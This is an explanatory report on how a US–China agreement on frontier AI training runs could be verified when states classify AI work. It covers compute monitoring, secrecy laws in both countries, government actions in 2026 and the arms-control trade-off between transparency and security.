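# Verifying AI agreements when frontier AI is classified

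## What has to be verified, and what secrecy hides

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In arms control, that evidence has mostly concerned weapons and the plants that make them. An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them) would require evidence about how many computers a state has, where they are and what they have been used for.

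States may refuse to give verifiers access to frontier AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, observes that major powers increasingly see frontier AI as a national security priority. A government that sees it this way can classify information about it, which makes the information a state secret by law and allows the government to punish anyone who discloses it to people without clearance. The government can also turn frontier development into a national project that it wholly or mostly owns or directs. Outsiders would then be trying to check a programme whose staff would commit a crime by sharing classified information with them.

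### Training runs, chips and data centres

A current AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. In a training run, computers pass huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to improve its outputs. A frontier run takes weeks or months. The resulting weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so a thief who copies them can use it without paying for the training.

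The work runs on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. This processing capacity is called compute, and analysts count it in chips or in operations performed. Because chips differ in speed, it helps to convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and a network fast enough for many thousands of them to work on one model.

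Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with compute, for reasons the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Chips are physical, so a monitor can find and count them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Examining the model itself would be more direct, but the Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

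Compute remains a stand-in for capability, which is what people worry about. Better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, that reasoning models can also gain new abilities from extra computation while answering, without a new training run.

### Evidence, findings and political judgement

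Monitoring is only the collection of evidence, such as satellite photographs, power readings and chip counts. Verification also requires an inference from that evidence, for example that a site could not have completed an undeclared training run in March. The inference nearly always carries some doubt. Measurements can't determine how much doubt is acceptable, so a government must decide.

Daley uses the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 as an example. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on seismology. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did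 not cover underground tests, which needed intrusive checking.

Opponents of a full test ban also had a real technical worry, that an explosion inside a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Estimates of how much this would help a cheat depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave, and each side could stress the assumptions that favoured it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about what size of undeclared run a regime must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

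*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the uses of compute a state has declared from finding those it has left out. For declared uses, a verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have whatever properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it has to confirm that the known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. This last task is a search, while the others are closer to audits, because even perfect instruments at every declared site may reveal nothing about a site missing from the list.

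### Three families of method

Methods of verification differ most in what they ask of the state under scrutiny.

Some verification methods don't need the consent of the state being checked. A state can use national technical means (NTM), which are its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, without entering the other state's territory. It can also use human intelligence, which is information from spies, defectors and other people with inside knowledge. Analysts can add public traces such as hiring, scientific publications and the movement of equipment.

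Other verification methods, including on-site inspections, staff interviews and records audits, require access. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a site under an agreement. In a challenge inspection, they come at short notice to a site that another party suspects, whether or not the host has declared it. Managed access rules let the host protect its secrets during a visit while still allowing inspectors to check compliance.

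The remaining family of methods, hardware-enabled verification, relies on special devices or functions on or beside AI chips that produce trustworthy evidence of where the chips are or what they do. Baker and colleagues describe three versions: security features inside the chip that log its activity, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use.

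These categories overlap. Hardware methods usually need access too, because somebody has to install the devices and check them for tampering. A whistleblower programme is an access method because it depends on the host state to tolerate and protect the people who use it, but an employee who secretly talks to a foreign service counts as a human intelligence source.

The families of methods also differ in how ready they are. Baker and colleagues think that staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware mechanisms that would work between states range from production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars,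 to total impossibility. A government negotiating with such divided advice could not count on the hardware being available.

### The reference agreement

What verification has to find out depends on what the parties have promised. The reference agreement used here comes from Daley. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Runs above that threshold are forbidden unless they are declared and monitored. The agreement does not limit capability, so both states can keep building, but each gets warning of what the other is about to build.

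Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two states would jointly run a technical secretariat, whose staff would receive tightly limited data on chip activity and check it against each side's chip inventory and evidence from other sources. If they found signs of a breach, they would request managed access. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

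Daley calls this case "deliberately demanding" and makes it conditional on both states wanting to avoid surprise. If a modest lead in frontier AI could become lasting and decisive, the leader would have no reason to give warning. The case is also simplified to two states, since a working regime would need others that host chips and cloud services.

We must also assume that the duty to declare covers classified runs. This matters for a simpler scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in which developers notify a government or international body before training, and the companies that rent out compute confirm the notice before they grant access. In a classified national project, the state may be the developer, the compute provider and the recipient of the notice, in which case the confirmation would give a foreign government little assurance.

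### The reference site

Now suppose that one of the two states has a classified data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the reference site. Assume that it draws about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip once servers, network and cooling have taken their share. Assume also that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40% of this maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The site then delivers

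100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Daley names no threshold. With one of 10²⁶ operations, a run that just reaches it takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

An undeclared run at the reference site is therefore over in a month, so any warning has to arrive within that month. In Daley's words, a regime that catches the run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A monitor who reviews the evidence every quarter would usually be too late. Building the site takes far longer than using it, so a foreign government might well know about the capacity before anyone uses it, but still not know whether a run has started.

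The 29 days move with the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the run takes 39 days and at 50% it takes 23. Many chips work about twice as fast on less precise numbers, which could cut the time to around two weeks unless the agreement says how to count such operations. Size matters more than any of this:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power at 1.3 kW per chip | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
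| 10,000 | 13 MW | about 290 days |
| 100,000 (reference site) | 130 MW | about 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | about 3 days |

A cheater using a small, inconspicuous site would need most of a year to complete a training run. Finishing before anyone reacts would require a site that draws as much power as a city. Splitting the run among several linked sites eases this trade-off but makes the run somewhat less efficient.

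In a year, the reference site can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for twelve runs of threshold size. If the state declares one run, the other eleven months of computing still need an explanation. The chips may have been used to answer users' questions, analyse intelligence or simulate weapons, none of which the agreement restricts.

### Six things a state may keep secret

"Classified" can describe different degrees of concealment. A government may announce a project but hide its location, or build a data centre openly but not disclose the work inside. It helps to separate six things a government might hide and ask whether the other party needs to know each one to check compliance with the reference agreement.

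| Object of secrecy | Does the other party need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Yes | A declaration of a run discloses it |
| Where it is | Yes | Nobody can match chips to buildings, or request access, without a location |
| How large it is | Yes | The number of chips limits how many operations are possible in a given time |
| What it computes | In part | The start, the total of operations, and whether the work is training |
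| Its weights and methods | Not in principle | The threshold concerns quantity of computation only |
| Its test results | No | The agreement sets no limit on what a model can do |

The first three are facts that a state might disclose once and update occasionally, though for some military programmes even a location would be a serious concession. The last two can stay secret under this agreement, but not under every agreement. Baker and colleagues discuss a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after testing whether those models make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Verifying compliance with that rule would mean verifying the test results.

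The hard part is verifying what the site computes. The other party needs to know that no large training run took place during the eleven undeclared months, but it doesn't need to know a model's purpose or training data. The evidence that no such run took place (network traffic, chip utilisation and workload records) may also reveal how the laboratory works and how fast the state can mobilise its chips.

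Verification can also require information about weights and methods. Suppose a state carries out a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, and later starts a second run of the same size from the resulting weights, bringing the model's total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The agreement would have to add such runs together, so a verifier would need some way to tell that the second run started from the first run's weights. Techniques that could establish this without showing the weights to anyone would be valuable.

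### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American version has the same content but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and notes that the fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US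 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

None of these reported terms provides for verification. An incident report is a state's own account of what went wrong, and the channel gives the recipient no way to check that account or learn of unreported incidents. The governments could also agree to use the channel to declare training runs in advance, but the American side has signalled limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

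In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the plans for the dialogue include sharing methods for testing models. Sharing methods would help the two sides mean the same thing by a test, but it would not reveal how a particular secret model had scored.

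Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese wording is looser. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase that does not mention military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

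Even with inspectors, this promise would be harder to check than the reference agreement. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs many chips and a lot of electricity for a definite period. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval and one that does not may run on identical hardware and differ by only one software setting.

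## How governments can classify or take over frontier AI work

A government can make AI work secret, take control of it, or do both. Researchers can also keep their work secret without a government. In 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld several of their own papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead and never had enough of it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts this episode while examining whether American law would let the government restrict or classify AI research.

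A government can also control AI work while keeping little of it secret. The Chinese agency that supervises centrally owned state enterprises has urged them to invest in computing and support open-source AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* When a state enterprise publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine the model even though the state owns its developer.

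### American instruments of secrecy

The US government classifies most of its secrets under an executive order, which a president can issue or change without Congress. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information. The government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or otherwise control it. The information must fall into a listed category, one of which is scientific and technological matters relating to national security. An authorised official must also judge that disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and the severity of the expected damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

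The classification system mainly binds officials, soldiers and contractors who hold clearances. The Espionage Act adds criminal penalties for disclosing defence information. However, Mark and Scher note that the government often handles leaks administratively, because a trial can expose more secrets.

Most frontier AI work cannot be classified because it does not meet the condition of government ownership or control. A training method that a company invents with its own money does not become government information just because it would be useful to a rival military. If the company had developed the same method under a government contract, an official could classify it, so greater state control makes secrecy legally easier.

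Nuclear weapons information is subject to a harsher rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, whereas Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The rule applies to everyone, including a student who has never seen a government document. People who communicate such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States risk prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them beforehand.

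The Atomic Energy Act has no category for AI, but it could cover a model that can explain how to build nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think such an explanation may count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model put it together from public sources. If anyone could extract the information from published weights, the weights themselves might be "born secret". A company that keeps its weights private and filters the model's answers might have a legal problem only with the answers. This reading of the statute is only plausible, because it relies on an analogy to a single case about a magazine article.

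Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. Orders last a year, and the government can renew them. They bind even private inventors who never took government money, although inventors can claim compensation. Mark and Scher trace this power to a 1917 statute. The power is poorly suited to AI because an order requires a patent application, and a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files one.

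### The constitutional limit on stopping publication

In American law, a prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance, and courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified Defense Department study. As Mark and Scher read the case, classifying a document does not by itself bar a newspaper from publishing it, so the government has to ask a court for an order. To get one, it must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

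The government won such an order in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that Morland had combined concepts in a way not previously disclosed. A federal judge in Wisconsin, with some apprehension, blocked publication. The order failed to keep the material secret because another newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government then dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the question, so the decision binds no other court.

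Mark and Scher ask whether the government could classify AI research in the same way. They think courts would probably treat research papers and training algorithms as protected speech, because people write them for other people to read and discuss. Weights, by contrast, are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. On this view, the government would have more freedom to restrict the release of a model than to suppress the paper that explains how to train it.

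A ban on private papers would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. The nuclear comparison is weaker here because the hydrogen bomb's power was already well known in 1979. As of September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

They also conclude that no agency has the authority now. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have expected Congress to clearly authorise agency actions of great political or economic importance. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for defence, would be a weak substitute because it is meant to increase the supply of things the government needs. Congress would have to pass a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act.

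The evidence has since moved somewhat in the government's favour. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, kept its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The Cairo Review argues that a company which does this has already conceded the main premise of state control. But that concession concerns a finished model. An attacker with a paper on training methods would still need a large data centre to train a model, so the government would struggle to show that publishing the paper would cause immediate damage. If the American government wanted secrecy, it would find it easier to restrict models or fund the research itself than to censor papers.

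The First Amendment also protects only people who want to publish. It does not help outsiders when a company chooses not to publish or signs a classified contract.

### China's state-secrets law

China's counterpart is a single statute, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in February 2024. Like the American system, it has three levels of secrecy. It lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets, and it lets the national secrecy administration add others. When officials are unsure whether something is a state secret, the national or a provincial secrecy department decides.

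China's state secrets law covers more of private business than the American executive order on classification does. It obliges all organisations and citizens to protect state secrets, and it does not generally require that the government own or control the information. The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad and remain under restrictions for a time after they leave their posts. Passing state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment. Chinese courts do not review secrecy decisions the way American judges did in the Pentagon Papers case.

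Under both systems, a government that decides to show inspectors secret information can still usually find a lawful way to do it. Chinese bodies may share state secrets with foreigners during international cooperation if they first get approval and the recipients agree to keep the secrets confidential. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act allows Restricted Data to be declassified, and Mark and Scher list verifying arms control treaties among the practical purposes of that provision.

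### The first steps of state control

Governments can control frontier AI work to different degrees. The Cairo Review expects the United States to start with reporting duties, then set conditions on release, then draw AI companies into defence and intelligence work, and to nationalise them only as a last resort. Events in 2026 followed this order only loosely.

The mildest step a government can take is to require developers to report on their work. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used above for the reference agreement. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's main order on frontier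 models does not require developers to report training runs, so if the United States signed the reference agreement, it would first need rules requiring its companies to tell it what they were training.

The Trump administration has focused on access to models before release. Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, which AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full, bars reading these provisions as authorizing compulsory licensing.

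How voluntary this is remains disputed. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, although the order gives the agency no explicit power to demand an unreleased model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

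Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House also withheld the voluntary framework, although the order classified only the benchmark and the threshold. A White House official defended the decision, saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said that it covers only closed models and calls for secure storage and detailed access logs during the government's review.

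Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the case on the group's behalf. In September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything redacted, as *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed. On 30 October it refused to release any part of 30 records, including the seven-page framework. It relied partly on the exemption for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). An official had discussed the framework in August as if it were unclassified, but by the end of October the government's position was that at least part of it was classified.

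Even a security agency doesn't need this much secrecy. De Mooy points out that the US government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger its export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An agreement with China would need at least that much openness, because neither side can declare everything above a threshold that only the other side knows.

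The government also made less of its AI testing public. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, used to publish its evaluations. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The department had already taken down its announcement of testing deals with three companies, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

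Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and in August the Democratic representative Khanna (2026) demanded the reasons for the block. The pause must have been either partial or temporary, because CAISI finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its findings, and its parent body, NIST, lists a later item on GLM-5.3. Anyone can download the weights of both models, so publishing the results gave away little.

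In the autumn the White House turned to private auditors. Six companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is to put them into practice. Clayton may also allow the industry to set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors could give Washington a better view of the companies, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on them, since American companies would have hired them at the White House's request.

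### From access to direction

In June the government went beyond examining frontier models and required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the executive order's voluntary approach. De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but gave the company no specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

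This happened in the same month that Trump signed an order disavowing compulsory licensing. The US government used existing export-control powers to switch off a private company's product for almost three weeks, and De Mooy notes that customers had no warning. The episode suggests that the government could make a private laboratory stop a training run if an agreement required it, provided the government knew about the run.

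Anthropic put Claude into classified government systems on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept such limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

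The designation does not order Anthropic to build anything, but it makes refusing more damaging to the company. The court's reasoning may matter more in the long run. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If armed forces adopt that view generally, they will want models that the developer can no longer access or alter, and perhaps models trained for them from the start. The law is unsettled, since a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

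Classified use of frontier AI is already well established. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to help companies secure their data centres. Neither source describes a classified frontier training run. As far as is publicly known, the American government still takes its models from companies that train them for commercial customers.

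### Ownership and the "Manhattan Project" for AI

The best-known proposal to go further is in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

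The commission's plan for a Manhattan Project for AI consisted largely of long-term contracts and funding for private AI, cloud and data centre companies, although the name suggests a secret federal laboratory. The original Manhattan Project also relied heavily on industrial contractors. Under such contracts, the government could classify the work without owning the companies.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against an open bid for dominance because it would provoke rivals into hostile countermeasures. Their argument is also relevant to the reference agreement, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide the locations of its chips, which the other party needs to know.

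Government ownership is still some way off. Trump showed interest in June 2026 in public stakes in the leading laboratories, and the government already holds part of the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning, and notes that a takeover would raise constitutional questions and compensation disputes that would take a long time to resolve. It considers an arrangement like the defence industry's more likely, in which private owners keep their companies but depend on the state, and much of the work requires security clearances. This forecast fits the events of 2026 better than sudden seizure does. That arrangement could make verification awkward, because a foreign government would have to deal with state secrets and company secrets in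 the same building.

### How China steers private companies

The Cairo Review argues that China has less need to nationalise its AI laboratories because it can influence them through "state steering". The state can review companies' cybersecurity, allocate computing capacity, direct the purchases of state enterprises and require companies to register their models. Party channels and informal guidance add further pressure. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise the laboratories overnight, which the Cairo Review calls partly true but mostly misleading.

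China has firmer control than the United States at the early steps because it requires companies to register their models, while American pre-release review is formally voluntary. Yet the Chinese government has reasons not to take ownership. The country's best laboratories depend on young engineers, commercial customers and open research networks, and a company that answered mainly to officials could lose its staff and fall behind. The Cairo Review predicts that even in a crisis, the government would first tighten licensing, mandate government access and give companies direct instructions.

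The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories, unlike the American companies, are deeply involved in their country's military industry. This is contested. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior American official had accused DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Chinese law allows the state to classify such work and punish anyone who discusses it.

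Each government also tends to assume the worst about the other's measures. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government will put national security ahead of a company's principles, while American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively state property. If both views are even partly right, each side will doubt a declaration that covers only government projects. The reference agreement avoids this problem by applying to all large training runs, whoever owns the chips.

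### What is classified today

Of the six objects of secrecy listed earlier, American classification has so far gone furthest with test results.

| Object of secrecy | Position in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| That the project exists | Not classified for the commercial laboratories, which advertise their work |
| Where it is | Generally not classified; the large commercial data centres are hard to hide |
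| How large it is | Generally not classified, though companies may keep exact chip counts confidential |
| What it computes | Mostly a company secret; classified where agencies use models for intelligence or military work |
| Its weights and methods | Company secrets for the most part, outside ordinary classification unless the government owns or controls them |
| Its test results | The NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified; some other results are public |

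This describes the commercial frontier. A separate government project could be secret in all six respects, and the public might not know it existed.

The same caution applies to China, where the decision to make a laboratory's work secret may itself be secret. Some leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which allowed an American agency to test GLM-5.2 without the Chinese government's permission.

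So far, the United States has mainly classified test results, which the reference agreement does not need. The agreement does need facts about the existence, location and size of data centres. These facts are still largely open because private companies do most of the work, but an official could classify them if the government paid for a data centre and controlled the information about it.

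## Why inspection and secrecy conflict

An agreement to limit weapons can leave both sides better off by saving them the cost of an arms race, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let inspectors look anywhere, and the fear of cheating doesn't explain why states refuse to do so.

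Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than they came to find out. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to reassure one side and safe enough for the other to accept. They call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

### The model step by step

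In the model, two states bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. One state, the host, could arm in secret, and the other, the monitor, tries to find out whether it is. In each round the monitor either makes a peaceful offer or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept any offer. It then decides whether to pay for secret arming, which may not succeed in that round.

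Without an agreement, the host arms because a stronger host can demand more. The monitor expects this and may attack or build up first, which is expensive for both. An agreement saves these costs, and the monitor can use the saving to reward the host for restraint. In slightly simplified notation, the host has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the saving, λ is the chance that one round of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the host would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is what the effort costs, and δ discounts the next round relative to this one. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises the left side, so an agreement can hold only if τ reaches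 some minimum. The minimum is higher for weapons that are decisive or quick to build.

Satellites and spies can sometimes reach this minimum on their own. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without using inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships.

When the monitoring state can't detect violations from outside, the host state has to give it access. The more the monitor learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. At some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the agreement, and it can't credibly promise otherwise, so the host refuses to grant that much access. If the most access the host will grant is less than the minimum needed to detect violations, no level of inspection will support an agreement, even though both states would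 gain from one.

The model also implies that if inspection revealed only compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. That result assumes the monitor can offer the host enough to make restraint worthwhile, which may be impossible if the host expects a lasting lead in AI.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

The main historical case is Iraq after the Gulf War. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and much of that became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

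Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to the regime's security.

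Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the war is less certain than their account of Iraq's behaviour, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed. But the case shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the site holds other secrets. A government that turned inspectors away from the reference site might be hiding a training run or protecting intelligence work on the same chips.

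### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how an agreement becomes possible or impossible. Suppose that an undeclared training run is worth 60 points to the host if nobody notices, and that getting caught costs it 40. If the chance of detection is p, the host's expected gain from cheating is

60(1 − p) − 40p = 60 − 100p,

so cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 60%. The security cost of access is the advantage it gives the monitor. Suppose that the monitor would break the agreement to exploit any advantage above 10 points.

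| Access | Chance of detection | Host's expected gain from cheating | Security cost at a commercial site | Security cost at a classified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared location and chip count | 40% | +20 | 1 | 4 |
| Scheduled visits and power records | 70% | −10 | 4 | 14 |
| Unannounced visits and full workload records | 95% | −35 | 8 | 40 |

At the commercial site, both kinds of visit deter cheating without exposing too much, so negotiators can bargain over the details. At the classified site, only the declaration exposes little enough to be acceptable, and it is too weak to deter cheating. The agreement fails there because a visit exposes more, even though it is just as likely to detect cheating.

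In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computation a verifier could rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. With power readings alone, a cheat could hide work equal to at least 41% of the declared machine's capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the most favourable conditions, this fell to about 6%. But re-running the work requires access to its code and data, which a classified site would most want to protect. Nobody has comparable measurements of how much that access would weaken security.

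### What classification changes

Classification can reflect a real increase in the harm that exposure would cause. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier at government facilities, especially weapons factories and military bases, because they hold other secrets. If the reference site also simulates weapons or analyses intercepted messages, inspectors would learn from its workload records when and how heavily the state does this work.

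Secrecy also makes outside observation less informative. Staff at a classified site publish less and risk prison if they talk, so the monitor has to get more of its evidence through access to the site, just when the host has more to lose by granting it.

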